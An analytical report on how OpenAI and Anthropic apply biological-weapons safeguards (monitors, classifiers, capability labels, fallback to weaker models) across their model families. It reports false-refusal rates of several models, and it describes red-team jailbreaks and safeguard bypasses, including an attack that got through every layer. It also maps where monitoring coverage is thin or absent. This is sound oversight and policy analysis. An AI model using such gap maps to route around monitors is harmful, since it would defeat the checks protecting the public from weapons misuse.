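The GPT-5 results support the idea that the monitor provided much of the protection. People could get past the model's own training fairly often, but according to OpenAI the monitor would have blocked all three of the biologists' useful jailbreaks. It would also have blocked 58 of the 60 Gray Swan examples that staff reviewed, and they judged the other two to be harmless answers that OpenAI's grading had wrongly marked as successes. Gray Swan's testers were blocked every four messages on average. As with o3, "would have blocked" is a judgement about finished conversations, and a real attacker who was blocked could change approach.

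All of this outside testing of GPT-5's biological safeguards was on gpt-5-thinking. Microsoft also tested gpt-5-thinking in a broader exercise, running almost a million adversarial conversations across 18 kinds of harm. OpenAI had outsiders compare gpt-5-thinking with o3, rather than with other GPT-5 models. Testers who had doctorates or were studying for them judged gpt-5-thinking safer on biological weapons in 60% of cases (margin of error 53% to 67%). These results are useful evidence about the strongest model, but they can't show how hard it was to get dangerous help from GPT-5 as a whole.

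FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, raised the most general objection. It warned that ChatGPT agent relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that the monitor could become a single point of failure. It still found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. A month later, FAR.AI thought parts of GPT-5's monitoring had improved but pointed out others that remained brittle. OpenAI replied that it was fixing some of these and would strengthen the system after launch. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because new jailbreaks would be hard to find and it expected to learn quickly of any that became public.

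Teran, who advises the biosecurity programme of the security nonprofit NTI, was more positive. She called OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent an example for the industry and praised the company for acting before it had proof of danger. She thought the real test would be how the safeguards worked in use, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaking and how quickly OpenAI would catch someone trying to exploit them.

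The UK AI Security Institute developed an attack on GPT-5 that got through every layer of safeguards, although it had details of the monitor and policy that an outsider would not have. OpenAI said it was patching the weakness, and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. That defence is reasonable where the flags exist, but much weaker for work done with a model whose traffic is not scanned.

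In October 2025 NBC News reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of at least four OpenAI models, including o4-mini and one called GPT-5-mini, according to AI Incident Database's *04-mini*. OpenAI acknowledged the findings and said it was refining its safeguards. The name GPT-5-mini could refer to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was under the biological monitor, in which case the result would suggest that the monitor failed. It could also refer to gpt-5-main-mini, which may have had no monitor, since OpenAI had not claimed to monitor it.

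### How far apart the models were

Applying safeguards to some models and not others makes most sense if the models differ clearly in what they can do. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 raise doubts about that. They found gpt-5-thinking and o3 about equally capable in biology, although OpenAI had decided in April 2025 that o3 was not High and in August was treating gpt-5-thinking as High.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
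|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

SecureBio also set longer tasks for versions of the two models without refusal training. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking was slightly weaker on two tasks, slightly stronger on one and almost identical on another. The public version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in these longer tasks, but rarely refused the shorter questions in the table. OpenAI's own tests also found little difference between the two models. On a new test of spotting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3.

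So the label changed while the ability it was supposed to track stayed about the same. OpenAI openly described gpt-5-thinking as still on the cusp of High, and said it treated the model more strictly mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates that might be more capable. That is a sensible way to introduce safeguards, and it did little harm in o3's case because o3 already had a monitor. But the same reasoning could have led OpenAI to label o3 High in April, so the absence of a High label is weak evidence that a model is safe.

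None of these results applies directly to gpt-5-main, the fast model. SecureBio's published comparison covered gpt-5-thinking, o3, versions of both without refusal training, and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's other tests provide some indirect evidence about gpt-5-main, but it is mixed. One test used short factual questions without web access, and another used difficult conversations about health.

| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Score on hard health conversations | Biological monitoring claimed |
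|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 46.2% | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 40.3% | Yes |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 25.5% | No |

The health scores support OpenAI's choice to put monitors on the thinking models. If harmful work in biology mainly takes careful reasoning about complicated problems, gpt-5-thinking-mini was more dangerous than gpt-5-main and needed the monitor more. The factual scores are evidence against that choice, because gpt-5-main scored more than twice as high as the small reasoning model and nearly as high as the large one. OpenAI's own account of how an attacker might use a model included asking for knowledge as well as help with analysis and troubleshooting.

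In OpenAI's tests for the o3 launch, GPT-4o, the fast model's predecessor, scored above the average human baseline of 40% on multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio later made that test harder, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon, but the result suggests that the fast models are more capable than a search engine.

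On this evidence, gpt-5-main was probably less useful than gpt-5-thinking for a long and difficult project, and a company could reasonably have given monitoring it a lower priority. The case for not monitoring it at all is weaker. The topical classifier was designed to be fast and use little compute, and it would have passed only the biology-related content it found to the slower monitor. OpenAI had already shown with o3 and o4-mini that it was willing to monitor models below its threshold, and it extended its biological safeguards to later fast models.

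## ChatGPT's fast models: cover extended release by release

In May 2026, about nine months after launching GPT-5, OpenAI first treated one of ChatGPT's fast models as High capability in biology. The model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had scored below expert level on two of OpenAI's four biology tests. In August, OpenAI replaced it with two models that it also treated as High. But OpenAI was still attaching its safeguards to models, and some models had more safeguards than others.

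### The Instant models before May 2026

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI called ChatGPT's fast model "Instant" and its reasoning model "Thinking". It released both versions of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to treat "GPT-5.1" as High in biology, as it had GPT-5. Readers could easily take that to include Instant, but the only GPT-5 model OpenAI had named as High was gpt-5-thinking, so the fast model may still have been outside the label.

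OpenAI clarified this six months later, when its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) called GPT-5.5 Instant "our first Instant model to be treated as High Capability" in biology. The Instant versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 were therefore not treated as High Capability. For GPT-5.2, the label applied to the Thinking version, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists as High.

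OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 without publishing a biology assessment. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5.2 Instant and has no section on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Three days later, OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which included such a section and treated the model as High. OpenAI released no GPT-5.3 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Instant, so by then it was updating its fast and reasoning models on separate schedules.

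A model can have a biological monitor without being rated High, as o3 did. But OpenAI wrote in May that it had "activated" the High safeguards, including automated monitors, for GPT-5.5 Instant, which suggests that the earlier Instant models did not have the full set.

The case for leaving out fast models had already weakened by November 2025, because GPT-5.1 Instant could reason before answering some questions and answer others immediately, which OpenAI calls *adaptive reasoning*. OpenAI had pointed to the gains in ability from reasoning when it put a monitor on o3 and o4-mini, and the fast model presumably now had some of those gains too.

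### Treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant four biology tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The table also includes the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI assessed three months later in *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Test | Expert line | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 350 questions | 22.1% in May, 31% in August | Above | Above |
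| Fixing errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | Below | Below |
| Knowledge that usually comes from experience, 60 questions | 80% | Above only if refusals count as correct | Above if refusals count as correct |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | Below | Above |

Between the two launches, OpenAI raised the expert baseline on the virology test from a typical expert in May to one at about the 80th percentile by August. On the experience test, it counts refusals as correct in one version of the score, so that the score doesn't understate the knowledge of a model that often refuses.

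The test on published procedures reveals little about GPT-5.5 Instant specifically, because every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below 54%. The last test, which OpenAI calls TroubleshootingBench, is more informative. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changed any steps taken from publications, and added realistic mistakes, so a model can't simply look up the answers. GPT-5.5 Instant scored below both the other models in the comparison and the expert line.

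The test results alone were weak grounds for the High label. OpenAI explained in some detail why it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but gave no specific reason for doing so in biology. It did warn that its tests set a lower bound on ability, since better prompting or longer attempts could draw out more. On that view, a company needn't wait for a model to beat experts before adding safeguards.

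The next release supports the decision, because Luna scored above the expert line on TroubleshootingBench by August. If OpenAI had waited for a fast model to pass that test, it would have gained at most three months without the safeguards and had less time to find their faults.

The stronger reason for putting monitors on GPT-5.5 Instant was how it responded to dangerous requests. OpenAI first tested the model with only its training as a safeguard. After seeing poor results on the synthetic prompts, OpenAI tested it again with the automated monitors running. The figures here are the share of responses that broke OpenAI's biology policy.

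| Prompts | Safeguards tested | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | Training only | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Synthetic, easier | Training only | 2.4% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Synthetic, easier | Training and monitors | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Synthetic, harder | Training only | 10.6% | 18.7% | 51.9% |
| Synthetic, harder | Training and monitors | 2.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

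On the harder prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant's training failed to prevent an unsafe response more than half the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-5.5 Thinking's. With the monitors on, about one Instant response in 13 still broke the policy, so the monitors stopped about 85% of its unsafe responses, compared with 73% for Thinking. Both figures are fairly close to the 80% implied by the recall figures OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent. The monitors may have done better on Instant because more of its unsafe responses were obvious.

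These prompts are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't mean that half of all worrying biology questions got a dangerous answer. A response can also break the policy without helping an attacker much, especially if it contains mistakes. Still, the results show a flaw in ranking models by capability alone. GPT-5.5 Instant was less knowledgeable than the thinking models but much more likely to give answers that broke the policy, so it depended more on the monitors.

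OpenAI described the poor results as regressions, but it compared GPT-5.5 Instant only with two thinking models. It gave no biology figures for GPT-5.3 Instant, the model's predecessor. If GPT-5.3 Instant's training was about as weak and it had no monitor, its users could have got forbidden answers to many of the harder prompts. The other safety tests don't show whether its training was that weak. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant did about equally well on requests for help with violent and non-violent crimes. GPT-5.3 Instant resisted jailbreaks better, but OpenAI called the results of that test directional rather than definitive.

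### Adjustable effort and the meaning of "a model's capability"

A capability threshold works best if each model has one level of ability, but a model's ability can vary with its *reasoning effort*, the amount of thinking it does before it answers. The same weights can produce a quick answer at a low setting and a much better one at a high setting.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Instant at low effort in ChatGPT but tested its cybersecurity capabilities at a higher setting, "xhigh". At that setting, the model performed about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High, so OpenAI gave Instant the same label. OpenAI acknowledged that Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It mentions testing above the deployed effort only for cybersecurity, and may have run the biology tests at either setting. If it used low effort, the biology scores understate what the model could do.

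The risk ChatGPT users pose depends on a model's low-effort ability only while they are limited to low-effort answers, and a company can lift that limit without retraining the model. In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for the effort of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. A rating based only on the lowest setting would have missed what those subscribers could get by moving the slider.

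Even the top effort setting can change, as it did when OpenAI introduced "max" with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 Pro adds computing in another way, by running several lines of reasoning in parallel with the same underlying model as GPT-5.5. OpenAI (2026) generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about Pro, but tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could change the risk. Low-effort answers are also improving, with OpenAI's internal score on professional tasks at the lowest effort rising from 52% for GPT-6 to 65% for GPT-6.2, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

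By August 2026 OpenAI's general rule was to measure capability at maximum effort, to find the upper limit, and safety at the lowest effort available in the product, because most people use that. Measuring capability this way is cautious, and it makes small models more likely to cross the threshold. Measuring safety at the lowest effort is probably cautious too, since OpenAI reports that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies and resist jailbreaks. But a biosecurity specialist would worry most about a jailbroken model working at maximum effort, and low-effort safety scores don't measure how often that happens.

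A company could in principle monitor only high-effort requests, but it would then need to set another cutoff and keep moving it as low-effort answers improved. A design based on the content of requests avoids this problem when deciding what to scan, because a request about growing a virus is equally hazardous at any effort setting.

### GPT-5.6: High in every tier

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that it treated all three as High in biology. OpenAI called this the first time that smaller and faster members of a model family had received a High label in any category. That claim seems to conflict with the labelling of GPT-5.5 Instant two months earlier, unless OpenAI doesn't count Instant as a smaller member of the GPT-5.5 family.

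OpenAI again described the biology label as a precaution. The models scored above OpenAI's expert lines on three of the same four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those tests might be saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. It added that further uplift studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

SecureBio provided outside evidence, but only about Sol. It found that Sol could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model's judgement had important limitations. Luna's label therefore depends more on OpenAI's own tests.

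The small models' training no longer lagged behind. In July, Luna responded safely to 94.6% of the most severe biology prompts and the larger Sol to 94.3%. On dual-use prompts, Luna scored 92.6% and Sol 91.1%. Luna, like gpt-5-thinking-mini before it, did about as well as the larger model. The scores don't show how much the fast models improved, because OpenAI used a different test from the one on which GPT-5.5 Instant did so badly.

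According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts with training as its only safeguard, while the best models refused more than 90%. The comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had switched off its system-level biology filters for the assessment and the best results came from models with both training and filters. SecureBio's measure is also stricter than OpenAI's, which accepts a safely general answer as well as a refusal.

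Extending safeguards to a fast model would be hard to justify if students and researchers constantly got refusals. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrongly refused about 30% of harmless requests involving advanced biology, GPT-5.5 Thinking about 8%, and Sol and Luna about 1% each. These figures include only refusals that come from the models' training, not false alarms from the monitors, so users would have seen somewhat more blocking.

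The two-stage monitor ran on all three models, and in OpenAI's tests it caught 94.8% of the biology cases it should have flagged. Sol and Terra also had *activation classifiers*, which work much like Anthropic's probes. If one detects a dangerous pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

Luna didn't have activation classifiers. OpenAI wrote that it had tailored the safeguards to each model's capabilities and required each set to reduce the risk sufficiently. A weaker model can reasonably have lighter protection, and Luna would have needed its own classifiers. But free users get Luna, and a banned attacker can open another free account. OpenAI didn't break down the monitor's 94.8% by model, so outsiders can't tell how much protection Luna loses.

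In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT's ordinary chats with new versions of Sol and Luna. It classified both as High and gave them the same safeguards as the July versions, which remained in Codex, its coding tool, and ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer tasks. OpenAI was therefore running two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol, and it repeated most of its biology tests on the new one.

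### GPT-6 and the newest models

OpenAI has continued to publish safety documents for separate releases. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another for GPT-6 Luna at the end of that month, and one for GPT-6.1 Terra. These models are very probably High in biology too, because they succeed models that OpenAI already treated as High, and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 the company didn't remove the label from its fast or reasoning models.

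The same inference applies to GPT-6.2, the newest release, although neither Mynavi News nor unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reported a biology rating for it. OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November 2026. It is available to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers but not on the Free and Go plans.

| Fast or small models | High in biology? | Basis |
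|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant | No | OpenAI's later statement that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | No | The same statement; no biology assessment in its card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes | Its card |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Yes | The family's card |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Very probably | Inference from GPT-5.6 |

### Whether covering every model is the same as covering every request

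The two designs are now hard to tell apart for someone using ChatGPT's main chat models. If each of those models has a biological monitor, a monitor checks a hazardous request whichever model answers. Users can no longer easily avoid the check through the router or by choosing another model from the menu.

But coverage still depends on a decision about each model. If the next cheap model tests below the High threshold, OpenAI's policy would let it enter the product without the High safeguards. A content-scoped monitor would cover it from the first day without anyone having to rate it.

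Models such as GPT-5.4 mini take over when users reach their usage limits. If no smaller member of a family was classified as High before July, GPT-5.4 mini wasn't either. OpenAI may have monitored it anyway, as it did gpt-5-thinking-mini, but without the High label it didn't have to. In that case, for part of 2026, a user could have started a conversation with a High model and, after reaching the limit, finished it with one that was not.

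Old models are another gap, which OpenAI closes partly by retiring them. It will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and generally retires models that are two generations old, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). The company's stated reason is to free computing power for newer models, but the policy also removes models that OpenAI rated under earlier standards. unwire.hk lists Chat, Work and Codex as the places where GPT-5.6 Sol will disappear, but not OpenAI's API for developers. If a developer can still buy access to an Instant model from before May 2026 through the API, High safeguards don't automatically apply to it.

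Sol and Luna are both covered, but their safeguards still differ. If the ordinary topical classifier misses a disguised request for help growing a virus, Sol's activation classifier may still catch it, while Luna has no second classifier at that stage. OpenAI applies the same content rules to both models, but how thoroughly it checks for forbidden content still depends partly on the model.

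## Claude Fable 5: biology requests passed to a weaker model

When a monitor in ChatGPT finds hazardous biology in an answer, it blocks the answer. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers instead. This fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at the launch in June 2026 and was later replaced by Claude Opus 5. The fallback makes the product safer only if the weaker model would be less useful to an attacker, and the published evidence for that is more limited than the evidence that Fable 5 is dangerous.

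### What happens to a flagged request

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory. Someone who attaches a virology paper and asks only for help with the grammar could therefore trigger a classifier.

If a classifier flags the request, the app runs it again on Opus in the same conversation. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Switching back to Fable 5 doesn't always work, because the flagged request remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifiers again.

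Automatic switching is on by default, but users can turn it off in the settings. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and retry or send it unchanged to a weaker model. The setting therefore affects convenience more than safety, because either way the user can get an answer to the original request from Opus but not from Fable 5.

A classifier can also stop Fable 5 partway through an answer, when the user may already have received some text from the stronger model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether that text stays on the screen. Presumably Opus then answers the request from the beginning, as it does with other flagged requests. The classifiers are broad, so they probably catch most laboratory requests before Fable 5 writes anything. Midway stops would then mostly affect requests that look harmless until part of the answer has been written.

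All this applies to Anthropic's own apps, including its programming tool, Claude Code. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

At launch, the classifiers flagged most biology and chemistry requests. Since Anthropic retuned them in August, they have mainly flagged dual-use work in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to a weaker model for any reason, including cybersecurity. That figure covers all users, so it is a poor measure of how often biologists were affected.

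### What Anthropic found in the underlying model

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the company could measure the danger by testing Mythos 5 without the extra classifiers.

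Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to create a new weapon.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had many earlier models, although it could not be fully confident. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic therefore added the broad classifiers to address a danger it considered serious but below the CB-2 threshold. It had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of a similar doubt.

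The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a generalist. Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

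Anthropic thought this suggested that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance if all the teams had been equally good (3/6 × 2/5). Anthropic also didn't report any teams working without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

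A second trial, which resembled the actual danger more closely, had five teams of three plan catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In separate testing, experts called the model the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

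The model stayed below CB-2 mainly because it rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued with it anyway. Anthropic also said it had not been able to check whether the model's biological designs would work.

The launch announcement is more positive about the model's originality, describing Mythos 5 as Anthropic's first model to consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses. The two accounts could both be right, since suggesting how a protein works is different from designing a complete project. But they give different impressions of how close the model is to CB-2.

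### How far behind the fallback models are

In August Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had made the stronger claim that Opus 4.8, the first fallback model, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's published scores support its own claim but give little support to Axios' claim.

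| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 56% | 47% | 84% |
| Data puzzles that human experts could not solve | 46.1% | 40.0% | 87% |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 44.8% | 39.6% | 88% |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures | 66.7% | 59.6% | 89% |
| Working out what a molecule does from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% | 91% |
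| Data puzzles that human experts could solve | 83.9% | 80.4% | 96% |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 59.3% | 58.2% | 98% |

Opus 4.8 did worse on every test in the table, though often not by much. Most of these tests measure ordinary research skills. Anthropic uses only the virology questions as evidence about weapons, and Opus 4.8 scored more than twice the expert average of 22.1% on those. Answering these questions is much easier than completing a weapons project, but a model with that score could clearly help with parts of one.

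Mythos 5 showed no advantage on another of Anthropic's weapons-related tests, one of its two long virology tasks. It scored 0.77, while Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8, scored 0.82. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that often skipped steps the marking scheme rewarded, and does not think Mythos 5 is less capable than Opus 4.7.

The test that Anthropic featured in its launch announcement also had mixed results. The models had to predict whether altered versions of the outer shell of a harmless virus, of a kind used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. Anthropic announced that Mythos-class models, its most capable tier, had beaten specialised protein models using only biological reasoning. According to the system card, every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward, including Opus 4.8, had done the same. The models differed more when Anthropic supplied potentially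 misleading training data. Opus 4.8's predictions got worse, while those of Mythos 5 held steady.

This result fits Anthropic's broader explanation that Fable 5's lead grows as tasks get longer and more complex. In a blinded comparison that also fits this explanation, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Short tests with one correct answer would probably understate a gap in judgement, and general rankings might too. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with fallback was only four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability.

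The best evidence would be a trial in which comparable teams plan the same project with each model. Anthropic ran such a trial in 2025 for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. For Fable 5, it published results from its planning exercises with Mythos 5 but no matching results for Opus 4.8. Without matching results, it is hard to tell how much help an attacker loses when the fallback happens.

Moving the fallback to Opus 5 gave flagged users a model that Anthropic acknowledges is better at biology than Opus 4.8, though still behind Fable 5 at long research tasks. The gap with Fable 5 is a reason to expect Opus 5 to give less help to an expert team designing a new weapon, but a much weaker reason to expect it to give less help to a novice trying to make a known one. Protection against novices therefore depends mainly on Opus 5's own safeguards.

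### The safeguards on the fallback model

Opus 5's classifiers allow more biology requests than Fable 5's. Anthropic has put its ASL-3 classifiers for weapons content on all its recent frontier models, and it describes Opus 5's biology safeguards as similar to those of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has both these narrow classifiers and broader ones that trigger a fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic is also factoring in signs of an account's trustworthiness, so how a request is handled may come to depend partly on who sent it.

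Since the August retuning, Fable 5 will probably answer if someone asks how manufacturers make the flu vaccine. If the person then asks for detailed laboratory help growing a live virus, the broad classifiers should flag the request, and Opus 5 answers as far as its training and narrower classifiers allow. If the person asks for help making a weapon, the safeguards on both models should prevent an answer.

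SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test that similarly divides biology into three tiers. SecureBio thinks companies should restrict the most dangerous topics, open potentially risky research to verified researchers, and let everyone ask about the rest. Anthropic is more permissive in the middle tier, because unverified users can still get an answer from Opus 5.

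Verified users can get the stronger model's answer through Mythos 5. Anthropic removes different classifiers for different customers. At launch, it planned to remove the cybersecurity classifiers for cybersecurity partners and the biology and chemistry classifiers for selected biologists. A cybersecurity partner who asked Mythos 5 about virology would presumably still encounter the biology safeguards.

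The fallback works only if a classifier flags the request. If the broad classifiers miss one, Fable 5 handles it with its full ability, and only its training and the narrow classifiers can still prevent an answer. Anthropic's launch announcement described over 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak, but that testing covered the cybersecurity classifiers and is little evidence about the biology ones.

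According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry publisher, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 under US export controls after an Amazon research report described ways to bypass the model's safeguards. The company restored access, with an improved classifier, after the government lifted the controls on 30 June. HLTH did not say whether the bypasses worked on biology requests.

### Later models and the same fallback

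In September Anthropic released a newer model, again under two names: Fable 5.1, which it sells to the public with extra biology safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. It introduced Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

| Model | Anthropic's biological assessment | Dual-use biology requests in Anthropic's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Less capable than Mythos 5 on most biology tests | Answers them; first fallback for Fable 5 |
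| Opus 5 | Better than Opus 4.8, but less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks | Answers them; current fallback |
| Fable 5 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached | Go to Opus 5, originally to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | CB-2 not reached | Go to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | CB-1 treated as reached, CB-2 not reached | Go to Opus 5 |

Although Opus is the weaker line, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as the Fable models because it found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as performing at Fable 5.1's level on most work.

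At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to send flagged requests to its most recent Opus model. Opus 5 remains the fallback because Opus 5.5 is nearly as capable in biology as the models it would stand in for. If Anthropic keeps Opus 5 in that role while its top models improve, the gap in capability between them will widen. The fallback would then withhold more help from attackers, but also from honest biologists.

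Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limits biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models because the Fable models block professional biology. Opus 5.5 also passes dual-use requests to Opus 5, so Opus 5 is the strongest Claude model that researchers without special access can use for dual-use work.

The Sonnet models seem to have their own biology safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop these weapons, though it was uncertain. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, a trusted access programme, offers more permissive biology safeguards on Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models. Including Sonnet would have little point unless its ordinary safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate biology. Sonnet models have probably kept something like the narrow classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Sonnet 4.5.

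The newest models follow the same pattern. Fable 5.2 has the same fallback as the earlier Fable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is available to vetted organisations and that life scientists can apply to use through the verification programme.

Anthropic has also restricted suspicious accounts to older models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Both of these much weaker models launched under ASL-2, without the real-time weapons classifiers. Unless Anthropic has since added them, it is relying more on the models' limited ability than on filtering. This extends the reasoning behind fallback, and it suggests that Anthropic does not consider Opus 5 weak enough for an account that has already raised suspicion.

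### Fallback, refusal or a monitored answer

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when users can already choose that model. Anyone can select Opus 5 from the menu and ask it the same question, so a refusal from Fable 5 would barely slow an attacker down. The fallback gives the attacker nothing new and saves honest users from having to switch models.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which a biology researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. The researcher used a service outside Anthropic's apps, where Opus 5.5 refused and Opus 5 gave an answer that an expert graded at 75%. In Anthropic's apps, the refused request would normally have gone to Opus 5, so an honest user would have got an answer of about that quality instead of a refusal.

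Two *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 85% on the same question. This was one harmless question, graded by the person who wrote it, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models would be equally good at dangerous work. But if they were, neither a refusal nor a fallback would withhold much from an attacker willing to use open-weight models.

The further Opus 5 is behind Fable 5, the more the fallback protects people and the more it frustrates honest biologists. If the two models are nearly equal, neither a biologist nor an attacker loses much in the switch. The fallback can't be nearly as good as Fable 5 for a vaccine researcher and far worse for an attacker posing as one, unless the two need different skills from the model.

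If a request is dangerous enough to keep from the best model, and the second-best model scores twice as high as experts in virology, the company should arguably refuse it on both rather than pass it to the weaker one. A refusal is much more effective when every sufficiently capable model in the product also refuses, because attackers look for gaps. Leong describes a case from May 2026 in which Claude refused to help someone at a military research institute with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. The person then tried to reach less restricted models.

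False alarms inconvenience users more when requests are refused than when they are passed to a weaker model. Anthropic could block almost all biology queries on Fable 5 at launch partly because Opus 4.8 still answered most of them. If Fable 5 had refused those queries instead, students and doctors would have had to switch models themselves. If Anthropic had applied the same broad block to Opus, these users would have had to leave Claude altogether. Refusal therefore works best with a narrow classifier, and Anthropic uses it that way for weapons requests.

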